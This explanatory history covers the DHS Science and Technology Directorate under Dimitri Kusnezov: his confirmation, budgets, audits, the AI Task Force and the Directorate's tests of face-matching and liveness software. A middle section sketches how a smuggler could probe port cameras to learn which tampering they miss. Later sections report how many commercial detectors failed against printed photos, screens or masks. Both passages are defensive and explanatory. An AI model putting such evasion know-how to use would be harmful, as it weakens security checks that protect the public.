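# The DHS Science and Technology Directorate under Dimitri Kusnezov, 2022 to 2025

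## The office and Kusnezov's confirmation, to September 2022

The Science and Technology Directorate is the research arm of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress formed the department after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by combining agencies responsible for borders, air travel, disaster relief and the coast. The Directorate is led by the Under Secretary for Science and Technology, who is also science adviser to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Dimitri Kusnezov, a theoretical physicist from the Department of Energy, held the post from September 2022 to January 2025. ChatGPT was released less than three months after his confirmation, and AI policy soon became part of the job.

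### What the Directorate does, and for whom

Congress created the Directorate in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, and it opened with the rest of the department in 2003. The Act assigns its responsibilities to the Secretary, "acting through" the Under Secretary. The first listed is advising the Secretary on research priorities. Others include carrying out research, development, testing and evaluation for the department, coordinating such work across it, and transferring useful technology to other agencies, states, cities and companies. Under another section of the Act, now 6 U.S.C. § 113, the President appoints the Under Secretary with the consent of the Senate.

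Most of the people who use the Directorate's results work outside it. According to NTSA's *HON Dimitri Kusnezov, Ph.D*, a speaker's biography from a trade association for training and simulation, the Directorate supports DHS's operational components and first responders across the country. The components are the agencies that do the department's daily work, such as Customs and Border Protection, FEMA and the Coast Guard. First responders are police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews, hardly any of whom are federal employees.

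The Under Secretary advises the Secretary on what a new technology can do, what harm it might cause and where research money should go. The Secretary can ignore this advice. The Under Secretary has authority over the research programmes. He chooses projects, funds universities and companies, and oversees laboratories such as the Transportation Security Laboratory in New Jersey, where staff test equipment for detecting explosives. But he does not command any of the Department's components. If the Directorate's engineers found that a cargo scanner missed too much, they could tell Customs and Border Protection, and the Under Secretary could raise the matter with the Secretary, but he could not order border officers to stop using the scanner.

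The Directorate is also small, with 445 employees and a budget of about $830 million in 2026. An Under Secretary who wants a technology used at the border has to persuade Customs and Border Protection, which employs more than 60,000 people, to adopt it.

### More than five years of acting heads

Temporary officials had done that persuading for more than five and a half years before Kusnezov arrived. Reginald Brothers, whom the Senate confirmed as Under Secretary in 2014, left in January 2017 at the end of the Obama administration. The Senate did not confirm a successor until September 2022, so the post had no confirmed holder during the first Trump administration or the first nineteen months of Biden's.

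William Bryan ran the Directorate as acting head for most of that time. Defense Daily's *Biden Nominates DoE Artificial Intelligence Official To Run DHS S&T* reports that he left in May 2021 after four years, so he would have arrived around the spring of 2017. Kathryn Coulter Mitchell, until then the Directorate's chief of staff, took over on 5 May 2021, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Dimitri Kusnezov Confirmed as DHS S&T Undersecretary*, and stayed for sixteen months.

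The Directorate's work continued in those years. In April 2020, Bryan presented its laboratory results on how sunlight and humidity affect the coronavirus at a White House briefing. But an acting head lacks standing, because the Senate has not confirmed them and staff know that a successor may arrive with other plans. This is probably a handicap for an office that relies mostly on persuasion, though nobody has a good way to measure it.

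### From nuclear theory to AI at the Energy Department

According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, Kusnezov earned degrees in physics and pure mathematics from Berkeley, spent a year doing research at the nuclear physics institute in Jülich, Germany, and then earned a doctorate in theoretical nuclear physics from Princeton. He was still a visiting researcher at Yale when the Senate confirmed him.

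In late 2001 he joined the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and he became its chief scientist. For some of his time there he directed the programme that simulates nuclear weapons on supercomputers. The United States has relied on these simulations since it stopped underground testing in 1992. His two decades inside a government science agency with very large computers, classified work and its own laboratories were more relevant to the later job than his physics.

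President Obama nominated Kusnezov in 2016 to be Deputy Administrator for Defense Programs, the official in charge of the weapons work, but the Senate never acted on the nomination. The Congressional Record (2017) for 3 January lists it among those returned to the President when the old Congress adjourned. A few weeks later, Brothers left the DHS post that Kusnezov would eventually fill.

Kusnezov was the Energy Department's Deputy Under Secretary for Artificial Intelligence and Technology from early 2019. According to the White House, as quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, he led the effort to bring AI into the department's missions and ordinary business, partly by creating a new AI office. The White House had reason to describe its nominee favorably, and its account does not give the results of his work.

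His role at the time of the DHS nomination is not quite clear. MeriTalk listed deputy under secretary as one of several posts he had held and said he was working on emerging technologies. Defense Daily described him as an official helping with international partnerships on AI. After the confirmation, HSToday and Potomac Officers Club still gave his 2019 title as current, which Potomac took from his LinkedIn profile. Whichever account is right, AI had been a large part of his work for nearly three years.

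### The nomination and the hearing

President Biden announced his choice of Kusnezov on 17 November 2021. Defense Daily's headline described him as an AI official, which was natural given his previous job.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held Kusnezov's hearing on 3 February 2022 (*Nominations of William J. Valdez to be Under Secretary for Management*, 2022). He appeared with two other DHS nominees, Valdez and Kenneth Wainstein, whom Biden had picked to run the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the committee, and Rob Portman of Ohio was its senior Republican.

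Kusnezov's prepared statement is about how to run a research office and does not mention AI. He treated science and technology as separate enterprises. The distinction matters for a budget because research into how something works may take ten years and fail, while a technology has a user waiting for it and usually a deadline.

He also wanted a balance between near-term and long-term work. Departmental laboratories argue over this balance because people in the field ask for a better scanner this year, not for the research that will make a different kind of scanner possible in 2035. In the statement, he described private partners as a route to operational use. The Directorate can pay for a prototype and test it, but somebody else has to manufacture it, sell it to a component and repair it when it breaks. He also said that no technology is a "silver bullet".

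Most research managers would agree with all of this, so it is little guide to what Kusnezov would fund. The statement does not mention AI, which seems odd given the Defense Daily headline, but less so given that in February 2022 ChatGPT's release was still almost ten months away. Kusnezov had just spent years working on AI, so the omission does not mean he thought it unimportant, but he did not ask the Senate for the job on the strength of an AI programme. His later statements on technology discussed AI far more, and by April 2023 he was co-chairing the department's AI Task Force.

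Portman asked Kusnezov about research security, meaning how to keep foreign governments from stealing taxpayer-funded work, and did not raise AI either. The exchange appears in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *At Hearing, Portman Stresses Need to Hold China Accountable for Rampant Theft*, a press release with a transcript of Portman's questions. He said the Directorate gave colleges and universities around $15 million a year in grants, out of the $150 billion in federal grant funding he wanted to protect, and asked whether Kusnezov agreed that those grants needed securing against Chinese espionage.

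Kusnezov began by telling Portman that science "thrives by being global", but that countries such as China were using American facilities to fill gaps in their own knowledge. He listed data, theft of intellectual property and "the general technology side" as worries. His answer reflects the distinction in his prepared statement between science, which needs openness to be good, and what people can build from it, where most of the danger lies.

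He then said that the Energy Department had handled the problem by having its intelligence and counterintelligence staff, its researchers and its laboratories' intelligence units meet and review the work together. This was possible, he said, because the department had all of them "under one roof" and was also a large funder of science. For DHS, he promised to work with the Office of Intelligence and Analysis and with other agencies that fund research, since no department could manage the problem alone. The answer was sensible but not very specific. In the new job, he would have to negotiate with other offices for much of what he had been able to arrange inside one department.

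According to the press release's opening summary, the nominees acknowledged the importance of Portman's bill on the subject, the Safeguarding American Innovation Act. In the release's transcript, however, Kusnezov answered "No, sir, I have not yet" when Portman asked whether he had looked at the bill. He agreed "absolutely" that research needed protecting, and said he had never worked with Chinese entities or taken Chinese money. Portman put more pointed questions to Wainstein, who had once reviewed a legal memo for a Chinese state-owned oil company.

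Portman had just visited the border crossing at Nogales, Arizona, and his last question was why DHS was behind on several pieces of technology: a biometric system for recording land travellers, equipment for finding cross-border tunnels, and surveillance towers. He asked Valdez rather than Kusnezov because the Under Secretary for Management, not the Directorate, is responsible for major acquisitions.

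All this comes from Portman's part of the hearing. The committee's printed record, *Nominations of William J. Valdez, Dimitri Kusnezov, and Hon. Kenneth L. Wainstein* (2022), runs to 246 pages, so his choice of subject is weak evidence of what the committee as a whole cared about.

### The votes, and two dates

On 9 February, six days after the hearing, the committee ordered the nomination favourably reported, which formally sent it to the full Senate with the committee's support. That day's entry in the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2022) gives no vote tally. It lists Kusnezov with two nominees for the White House budget office, but does not include Valdez or Wainstein.

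He then waited seven months until the Senate confirmed him on 8 September 2022, 295 days after Biden's announcement. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2022) for that day lists two roll-call votes, both on judges, one of whom was confirmed by 48 votes to 47. The Senate confirmed Kusnezov without a recorded vote, as it did a district judge, an ambassador and a US attorney. By September, at least, he faced little opposition. The delay therefore looks more like a backlog than a dispute, although a single senator can hold up a nomination for months without any record of it in the *Digest*.

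Some accounts start his term on 29 September 2022 instead. The Senate cannot have confirmed him that day, because he is not on the list of confirmations in the Congressional Record (2022) for that date.

The Senate confirmed Kusnezov on 8 September 2022, and he probably took office the same day. Before a confirmed nominee can take office, the President must sign a commission and the nominee must take an oath. Both happen outside the Senate, so the Congressional Record does not help to date them. *Dimitri Kusnezov, PhD*, a biography from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, where he worked after leaving government, counts his service from 8 September, but biographers often use the confirmation date for convenience.

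## Emerging technology and the science adviser's role, 2022 to 2024

In his first sixteen months in office, Kusnezov gave much the same warning about new technology to students, government contractors, a reporter and podcast hosts. He thought the main danger would usually come from people combining several inventions rather than from a single one, and that past trends would be a poor guide to what they made. If he was right, the Directorate had to do more than improve the equipment that border officers and airport screeners already used, but from 2024 it had much less money for any of this work.

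### Cheap parts, many combinations

In December 2022 Kusnezov visited NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Directorate funds. According to NCITE (2022), he told students there that technology had become so accessible that virtually anyone could innovate, and that the world would change in unexpected ways as a result. He said that no problem the government cares about "can be handled by a single domain expert", and that he wanted people from different fields to work together and take risks.

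By the following April, Kusnezov had described his focus more precisely as "how new technologies can combine to create new functionality or threats", in AFCEA's *On Point*, a question-and-answer piece from an association for military communications and electronics. Commercial markets make these technologies cheaper and easier to use, and connected people can build "low-cost, disruptive surprises" out of them.

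The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of technologies. In a July 2023 interview with Federal News Network, Kusnezov listed drones, gene splicing, nanoscience, additive manufacturing (3D printing), AI and quantum technologies. Those six can be combined in 57 ways, 15 of them pairs, and twelve technologies can be combined in 4,083 ways. Hardly any of these combinations would be useful to a smuggler, so the totals don't measure danger. But an office with one expert for each technology could still miss something built from two of them.

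In ITSPmagazine's *CES 2024 Coverage*, a podcast recorded after the January 2024 consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, Kusnezov compared new technologies to Lego blocks and AI to the glue between them. He also thought AI was moving faster than most of the others.

### How a gap opens

Kusnezov's own example in the AFCEA piece is that smarter systems, enabled by new networks, sensors and edge devices, can create gaps in "enterprise systems". He gave it in one sentence without developing it, and its terms need explaining.

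A smarter system is a program that makes or recommends decisions from data, usually by machine learning. The networks are 5G and its successors, which link large numbers of devices with little delay. Sensors include cameras, microphones and radiation detectors. An edge device processes data where it collects them, like a camera that reads a number plate itself instead of sending the picture to a data centre. Enterprise systems are the shared computer systems an organisation runs on, such as those that manage its case files and door passes. A gap is a weakness that the organisation's defences do not cover and that someone could use to make these technologies produce a wrong result.

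Suppose a port buys cameras that automatically flag containers that look tampered with. The cameras send their results over a 5G network to a program that selects which containers officers open. A smuggler ships a few dozen harmless containers, notes which ones officers open, and learns what kind of scuffed paint the cameras ignore. The smuggler then ships drugs in a container with that kind of paint. The port's cyber defences have nothing to detect, because the network delivered the camera's result correctly and no intruder logged in. An engineer who had tested each part separately, on ordinary containers, might well have passed all of them.

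The smuggler in this case is attacking an AI system, which is one meaning of "adversarial AI". Kusnezov was referring to this meaning when he told Federal News Network that "you don't even have to touch a system to subvert its intent". He contrasted this with cyber security, where the attacker wants to inject code. His basic point holds, though the contrast is slightly overstated, since many ordinary attackers get in with a stolen password and inject no code.

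Kusnezov also used the phrase for AI in an attacker's hands. In a keynote speech on 18 April 2023, reported in GovCon Wire's *DHS' Dimitri Kusnezov Shares Vision for AI, Quantum & Other Tech Developments*, he gave deepfakes (faked video, images or voices) as his example of the adversarial side of AI. Defending against deepfakes by checking people's identities is different work from testing the port's own cameras, but Kusnezov treated both as parts of one big area. That grouping is reasonable in a speech but unhelpful for writing a budget.

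### What "non-linearities" means

In a linear system, two causes together produce the sum of the effects each would produce alone. Combined technologies can violate this rule. A cheap drone and a face-recognition program are each a modest worry, but a drone that can look for a particular person is a much larger one.

In the April keynote, Kusnezov spoke of "the non-linearities of how people will exploit technologies" that commercial demand will build into the next networks. An HSToday profile of him instead describes the convergence of the technologies themselves as non-linear. The difference matters in practice because engineers can study converging technologies in a laboratory, but to learn how people will exploit them, the Directorate also needs to know what smugglers and foreign governments want and have already tried.

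On the podcast, Kusnezov used the word in a third sense, saying that in a linear world tomorrow is an extension of yesterday. But non-linear change can also be predictable. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades, and the industry forecast this fairly well. Kusnezov needs another premise to conclude that non-linear change is unpredictable, and the wording of his keynote provides it. People choose what to build, and attackers have every reason to choose something the defender has not prepared for. This is a good reason to distrust trend lines, but a weaker reason to distrust them everywhere, because attackers also copy each other and reuse whatever worked last year.

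### Two jobs for one office

On the podcast, Kusnezov said that DHS usually responds to a crisis by sending people. If a fire in Maui, a flood in California and a hurricane in Florida come close together, the department surges staff to each and then returns to normal. In a linear world, he argued, this is good enough, and the Directorate can leave suppliers to improve their products by a few per cent a year. But if crises come too often, the department can't return to normal and runs out of people.

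The Directorate has to improve the components' current methods and also tell the department whether those methods will still work later. Kusnezov called this "the balancing act we have to manage" in the Federal News Network interview. He also linked the two jobs to the distinction between science and technology in his 2022 statement to the Senate. Science, he said, is about decisions and what to worry about, while technology is about actions and helping the people who rely on it.

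The DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *S&T Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Strategic Plan* (2021), published a year before Kusnezov arrived, already promised to support the components' immediate needs while preparing for future threats. Kusnezov added a reason to think this preparation might be urgent.

Work that the department's components request is harder for the Directorate to drop than studies of future technology. Kusnezov told Federal News Network that the Directorate got its priorities "from the components directly". The Coast Guard, for instance, gives the Directorate a list of its top worries, and staff work out which ones technology could solve and whether somebody already sells the solution. The Coast Guard will complain if the Directorate drops a radio project, but probably no one will complain about the loss of a study of how radio might become useless.

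The two jobs also need some of the same people. An engineer who can improve a baggage scanner's software could probably also work out how to fool it, but cannot do both at the same time. Kusnezov said that the government struggles to hire such specialists for projects with an end date, so the Directorate also eased the shortage by paying for work through contracts, grants and the Energy Department's national laboratories.

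### The budget

The directorate's funding fell. The figures below are net discretionary appropriations, the amounts Congress approves each year from the Treasury. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Enacted, $ million | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 886.4 | – |
| 2023 | 900.5 | up 1.6% |
| 2024 | 741.6 | down 17.6% |
| 2025 | 741.6 | none |

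The 2022 figure, from the Congressional Research Service's *Comparing DHS Component Funding, FY2023* (2022), leaves out $157.5 million in one-time funding. Congress had set the 2022 budget before Kusnezov arrived. For 2023, it gave the Directorate almost exactly what the administration requested.

In FY2024, the Directorate received $158.9 million less than the year before and $145.5 million less than requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comparing DHS Component Funding, FY2024* (2024). The final figure was lower than both the $789.6 million the House had passed and the $763.3 million the Senate's appropriations committee had approved.

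The explanatory statement for the 2024 law (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) puts research and development funding $125.7 million below the request, which is 86 per cent of the Directorate's total shortfall. Most of the rest came from construction and the closure of the old animal disease laboratory on Plum Island. The statement gives no reason for the research cut. Congress encouraged the Directorate to use the reduced funding to keep supporting detection dogs, a port security testbed and two joint programmes with Israel.

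Congress gave University Programs, which funds centres like NCITE, everything requested. This is some evidence against the idea that foresight lost out because it had weaker defenders, but the statement does not separate foresight from other research spending.

For fiscal year 2025, the administration requested $836.1 million for the directorate and the House passed $717.6 million. In March 2025 Congress instead extended the previous year's amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comparing DHS Component Funding, FY2025* (2025). Kusnezov had left two months earlier. In April DHS cancelled the university centres' agreements along with other research grants, according to Washington Technology's *DHS cancels S&T grants under a new mission focus for the directorate* (2025).

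### What the auditors found

Kusnezov inherited problems in how the Directorate managed its research. In early 2022 the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reviewed 24 of the Directorate's research projects and found that 22 had no project plan. HSToday reports that 14 of the 24 also had managers without the required certification, and that some paperwork for protecting sensitive information was incomplete or unsigned. The Directorate accepted the recommendations on sensitive information and promised to carry them out by 31 January 2023, so the last months of that work fell to Kusnezov.

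The House later took up a bill, described in *House Report 118-887*, that would require the Directorate to establish a process for protecting sensitive information and put special clauses in its contracts. These requirements were close to what the Inspector General had recommended. Either the promised fixes had not satisfied the bill's supporters, or they wanted them in law anyway.

A second audit, in August 2024, bears on Kusnezov's argument. It covered research on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, for which the Directorate had received the extra $157.5 million. Petersen (2024), in *DHS S&T Must Improve Critical Infrastructure R&D Project Management, Says OIG*, reports that the Directorate did not rank these projects by risk across the department. It had not set or updated department-wide priorities and instead relied on the components' own processes. The Inspector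 General also found inaccurate or incomplete project data and staff who did not follow the Directorate's own management rules. Officials agreed with all four recommendations, including one to use strategic plans and threat assessments when choosing projects.

Kusnezov had said that the directorate took its priorities from the department's components, but also that somebody must look past what the components ask for. Nearly two years into his term, the auditors found a working process for setting priorities based on the components' needs but, in this part of the research at least, no formal process for looking beyond them.

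The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found a related weakness in October 2024. *Federal Research Centers* (2024) examined the non-profit research centres that DHS pays for long-term and specialised work. The Directorate checks proposed projects there for overlap with other research, but five DHS components with their own research money did not have to tell the Directorate how they used it. The Directorate also did not make the quarterly updates that the law requires to its list of the department's research. Without a complete view of current research, it will have trouble judging what is missing. DHS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and expected to deal with several by September 2025. GAO's entries, some updated in January 2026, still list all eight as open.

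### A warning or a set of priorities?

Kusnezov's own statements are strong evidence that he offered only a warning. "I can't forecast what'll happen," he said in the April keynote. He told Federal News Network that he was "not a fan of strategic plans", because it made no sense to fix an end point in a world that changes unpredictably. On the podcast he said that people preparing for an uncertain future will usually be wrong, and that changing direction should not count as failure. This is sensible advice for a researcher, but it is hard to apply as a standard for a public office, because any surprise confirms it and a quiet year does not count against it. He did not say in any of these interviews what share of the budget should go to the longer term.

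The plan that followed does not help much. In May 2024 DHS released its first department-wide research plan, which the Secretary had told the Directorate to develop in 2022. Kusnezov praised it as a "visionary roadmap" in the department's announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *DHS releases innovation, research, and development strategic plan*. It names eight priority areas for 2024 to 2030:

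- advanced sensing
- AI and autonomous systems, including ways to deal with adversarial AI
- biotechnology
- climate change
- communications and networking
- cybersecurity
- data integration, analytics, modelling and simulation
- digital identity and trust

Almost any homeland security project would fit at least one of these. They are also separate headings, though Kusnezov's whole argument was about how they interact. Defense Daily's *First Ever DHS Innovation Plan Lays Out Long-Term Research Priorities* notes that the plan came without an investment plan. The Directorate was to write spending roadmaps later, in time for the 2027 budget according to DHS, or the 2026 budget according to MeriTalk's *DHS Pinpoints Emerging Tech Investments for Next 7 Years*. On DHS's date, the first budget year the roadmaps could affect would begin more than twenty months after Kusnezov left.

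The case for the other answer is stronger than the plan suggests. The Directorate does not need a forecast to test the claim that present methods will stop working. Its staff could simulate three simultaneous disasters under FEMA's deployment plan and find the point at which the agency runs out of people to send. They could also test the port's cameras, network and selection program together while someone tries to deceive them. Both exercises follow from Kusnezov's view and would produce results that a DHS component could dispute.

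Kusnezov also made adversarial AI a priority for 2023, saying in April that he was "trying to get my head around that this year". In December the Directorate released a study of the subject, one of four papers that Executive Gov describes as options for a department facing "an unusual degree of change". Judging by the titles listed in an NTSA conference handout, the study covers adversarial AI threats and ways to reduce them, and another paper covers uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind tools like ChatGPT.

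Another of the four came from a workshop with Harvard on the Arctic and Alaska. Kusnezov had explained on the podcast that as the ice retreats, ships will take northern routes and the Coast Guard will need to search and rescue in places where it now has little presence. This is probably his most useful example, since it gives a particular component something specific to prepare for. But it depends on extending a trend that scientists have measured for decades and can project with some confidence, and he said the department could no longer rely on that kind of forecasting.

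## The AI Task Force and the plan for testing AI, 2023 to 2024

On 20 April 2023, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas sent Kusnezov a memorandum creating a department-wide AI Task Force, which Kusnezov was to chair jointly with Eric Hysen, the Chief Information Officer. Within a year, Hysen was choosing and approving AI projects, while Kusnezov's main role in AI policy was to test whether the systems worked.

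### The four tasks

Government Executive's *The Homeland Security Department Announces Its First-Ever AI Task Force* (2023) describes the group as "focused solely on combating negative repercussions" of AI. In fact three of its four tasks were to put AI to use, as the list in FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security* makes clear:

- trade: screen cargo and identify goods made with forced labour
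- fentanyl: detect shipments, intercept the chemicals used to make the drug and target criminal networks
- child sexual exploitation: improve the forensic tools that investigators use to find victims and identify abusers
- critical infrastructure: assess, with industry and universities, how AI affects the department's ability to protect it

Only the infrastructure task was about what AI might do to the country's defences. Kusnezov had raised that question two days before the memorandum. According to Defense One's *DHS Is Trying to Predict How AI Will Be Used for Harm* (2023), he warned that automated parts of water and power networks would communicate through embedded code that nobody would be aware of.

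Accounts of the deadlines differ. Edwards (2023) reports in *Alejandro Mayorkas Launches New DHS AI Task Force & 90-Day Departmentwide Sprint* that the group had 60 days to produce a concept of operations and a progress report. FEDagent gives 45 days for the concept of operations, then a progress report every 60 days. FEDagent's version is probably right, since it accounts for both numbers. Mayorkas set the group up for one year, with an option to extend.

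Six months later, the task force was still mostly surveying the components. Kusnezov told a technology forum in October 2023 that it had been asking them where they stood with AI and where they wanted to go, MeriTalk reports. He said it would next look for larger opportunities and report in early summer.

He later claimed a large gain in one of the four areas. AFCEA's *Leveraging AI To Keep Pace With Nonlinear Change* quotes him as saying that AI tools had produced a "50 times improvement" in the speed of child exploitation leads over the past year. Agents in these cases sift through millions of images, so a big speed-up is plausible. But faster leads don't necessarily mean more rescued children, and Homeland Security Investigations, the DHS agency that pursues these cases, deserves much of the credit for any results that followed.

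For fiscal year 2025, the administration requested an extra $5 million for AI adoption across the department, including the task force's charter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)*. The money was for work such as planning computer infrastructure and preparing data for AI models, and the description does not mention testing. That fiscal year began more than seventeen months after the memorandum, so the administration expected the task force to last beyond its first year. Congress later held 2025 funding at the previous year's level, so the department probably never received the increase.

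### Mace's objections

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the task force "a positive step". Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and government technology. In a letter to Mayorkas on 15 May 2023, which the House Oversight Committee (2023) published, she wrote that her subcommittee wanted the task force to succeed but that the task force seemed to neglect border security.

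Her evidence was that the memorandum did not contain the terms "illegal immigration", "irregular migration", "border patrol agents" or "border security". None of the four tasks covered migration, so her point is fair on that subject. It is weaker on the border in general, because two of the tasks were screening cargo and looking for fentanyl, which Customs and Border Protection does at the border.

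Mace also objected that the task force would add to an already fragmented approach to AI. She listed a White House blueprint for an AI bill of rights, a planned Commerce Department report on AI risks and a pending executive order on investment in China. She wanted one federal approach that would complement the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

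Her examples deal with quite different problems, and DHS would have needed rules for its own cameras under any national policy. Still, the department soon had overlapping plans of its own. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS component that helps protect computer networks, published an AI roadmap in late 2023, a few months before DHS published one for the whole department.

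Mace asked for a staff briefing by 25 May, not a written answer. Such briefings are normally private, so DHS may have replied without leaving a public record.

### Hysen approves, Kusnezov measures

In September 2023 the department issued two policies that the task force had developed. Mayorkas also made Hysen the first Chief AI Officer while keeping him as Chief Information Officer. DHS (2023) said in a press release that the new officer would promote AI innovation and safety within the department and advise the Secretary on AI. Kusnezov was still the Secretary's science adviser, so Mayorkas now had two official advisers on AI, of whom only Hysen also ran the department's computer systems.

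One of the policies covered buying and using AI. Components could use it only where it improved their work and complied with the Constitution and civil rights law, and they could not use it for indiscriminate surveillance. HSToday reports that DHS also promised a risk management framework to evaluate every use of AI early on and a formal directive within twelve months. Hysen, Kusnezov and four other senior officials were to set up an AI Policy Working Group to recommend permanent rules.

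The other policy, Directive 026-11, covered face recognition and face capture. Face recognition, in the definition quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, "compares an individual's facial features to available images or video". Face capture means only taking a usable picture of a face. The directive required DHS to test every use of either technology for bias, including uses already in service, and to repeat the tests periodically. US citizens could opt out of face recognition in specified uses outside law enforcement, and officers could not take enforcement action based on a match alone.

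This directive also divided the work. Hysen oversaw the purchase and management of the systems and, with the head of the relevant component, approved their use. Kusnezov provided scientific support, set the measures of accuracy and developed the testing procedures. Robert Silvers, the department's policy chief, led on strategy and compliance.

The separation was sensible, since officials who want to use a system should not also be the ones who test it. But it left Kusnezov, as usual for an Under Secretary, with no power to withdraw a system that failed his tests. The directive disappeared from the DHS website soon after 14 February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*.

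### The Directorate's share of the roadmap

In March 2024 Mayorkas and Hysen released the department's first AI Roadmap, its plan for the year. Most of the projects in it belonged to other offices. MeriTalk reports that Hysen chose three pilots of generative AI from dozens of proposals:

- Homeland Security Investigations would search and summarise investigative reports.
- Citizenship and Immigration Services would train immigration officers.
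- FEMA would help local governments write disaster plans.

Hysen's office would also build an "AI sandbox" where staff could experiment with language models, and CISA would evaluate AI for finding and fixing security flaws.

The Directorate was to lead on testing. According to Federal News Network (2024), the plan included a working group on test and evaluation and a "federated AI testbed", which would provide "independent assessment services" to components and to "homeland security enterprise operators". These operators include organisations outside the department, such as state police forces and port authorities.

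"Federated" means that several facilities work together but keep their own staff and equipment. This suited the Directorate, which already had explosives specialists in New Jersey and face recognition specialists in Maryland and had no reason to move them into one building. An assessment is independent if the people running it neither sell the system nor depend on its adoption.

The roadmap's commitments for 2024 were limited to one initial use case, setting up the testbed's capability, and a five-year execution plan. Components that wanted their own systems assessed could not tell from it when the testbed would be ready for them or what an assessment would cost.

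The Directorate was also to publish an action plan on testing. Passenger Terminal Today lists the plan's five topics as pilots and use cases, training and test data, buying AI-enabled systems, using AI to do testing, and "AI-enabled adversaries".

### Was the Directorate to evaluate misuse?

The phrase "AI-enabled adversaries" is the closest either outlet's account comes to an assignment to evaluate how terrorists and criminals might misuse AI, but it is not very close. In a plan about testing DHS systems, the phrase could mean checking whether an airport camera still works when an attacker uses AI to fool it. Testing whether a chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent is a different project that requires different experts.

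President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required a report on how AI affects chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. DHS prepared it with its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, rather than through the Science and Technology Directorate, and sent it to the President in late April 2024. According to Executive Gov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*, the report found that AI combined with gaps in US regulation could lead to dangerous research, intended or not, and that AI could also help detect and prevent such threats.

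The Directorate's own contribution was its December 2023 paper on adversarial AI. At the October forum, Kusnezov had described some of the threats posed by attackers using AI. An immigration officer might conduct a video interview with an applicant who does not exist. Automated voices might flood an emergency call centre, each claiming to be hiding from a gunman in a school and able to answer the operator's questions. A laboratory could test both cases by measuring how often trained officers and operators are fooled, but the paper was a study of threats and not a test of this kind.

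### How to test a face matcher

The Directorate did have a working example of independent assessment, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, which it began in 2023. This was a series of tests of software that lets people prove their identity from home, for instance by photographing a driving licence and taking a selfie to open a bank account. One part tested whether software could match the selfie to the photograph on the licence. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* describes this part in detail.

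The testers first had to define failure for face-matching software, which can fail to extract a usable face from an image, reject the card's rightful owner or accept an impostor. The benchmark for each of the first two errors was 1 per cent. The target for accepting impostors was one in 10,000 attempts, in line with a forthcoming NIST standard.

The researchers then needed images, but according to John Howard, one of the researchers, nobody in the summer of 2023 had a set of ID cards and selfies from the same people. The Directorate therefore recruited 1,633 volunteers, who each took two selfies on each of three phones, one under controlled conditions and one not. New images also make the test fairer, because developers can train their software on public collections of faces, and it will do better on those faces than on strangers' faces.

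Eighteen companies applied and the Directorate accepted sixteen. The companies sent in their software, and the testers ran it offline to protect the volunteers' privacy. Because the testers knew who was in every picture, they could score each answer as right or wrong.

Fourteen of the sixteen systems extracted a face from more than 99 per cent of the selfies. Only six did as well with the ID cards, and the failures often occurred because the picture of the card was rotated. Twelve systems went on to compare the two faces, and two of those rejected more than 90 per cent of rightful owners. The median false rejection rate at the matching stage was about 0.2 per cent.

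Measuring how often a system accepts impostors takes many more comparisons, because a good system rarely accepts them. If the true rate were one in 10,000, testers who made 1,000 comparisons would usually see no false acceptances and learn almost nothing. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the testers made more than 500,000 comparisons, enough to expect about fifty false acceptances at that rate.

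An impostor of the same sex and race as the victim, and of similar age, was about ten times more likely to be accepted than a random one. A system set to accept one random impostor in 10,000 would accept roughly one in 1,000 of these. This matters because a thief with a stack of stolen licences will pick the one that looks most like him. The researchers suggested setting the target acceptance rate ten times lower to compensate.

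One of sixteen systems met every benchmark. The Directorate published the results under aliases, so buyers could not look up a particular product. Four companies that took part in the series have revealed their own scores, but companies with bad scores have little reason to do so.

Other parts of the series were less reassuring. One tested whether twelve systems could tell 1,000 real ID cards from 1,000 fakes, but the Directorate did not publish the detailed results. Another tested whether software could detect a printed photograph, a screen or a mask held up to the camera. Two of the six systems that required the user to do something, such as blink, stopped every attack, as did two of the fifteen that only analysed a picture. The systems that required an action also rejected many honest users, including 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over.

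These detectors had worked on well-lit pictures taken with staff supervision. In September 2024 the researchers tested nine commercial ones under worse conditions, with 634 volunteers. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven kept false alarms about honest users below 3 per cent on all three phones in office light, four did so when an app took the selfie automatically, and one did so in near darkness. One system made no errors in office light but rejected 66 per cent of iPhone users in the dark. The researchers did not measure whether darkness also let more attackers through.

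Howard and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. Technology tests use stored images, scenario tests put people through an imitation of the real process, and operational tests take place in the real setting. Each kind is more realistic than the one before, but costs more and is harder to repeat. The detector results are a good reason to pay for the more realistic tests.

Face matching is also an easy case for a testbed, because two pictures either show the same person or they don't. To test a language model that summarises investigative reports, testers would first have to agree on what a good summary is, and then pay experienced investigators to judge hundreds of them. The roadmap's testbed was supposed to handle AI in general, so much of its difficulty came from tasks like summarising.

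### Cameras at airports and borders

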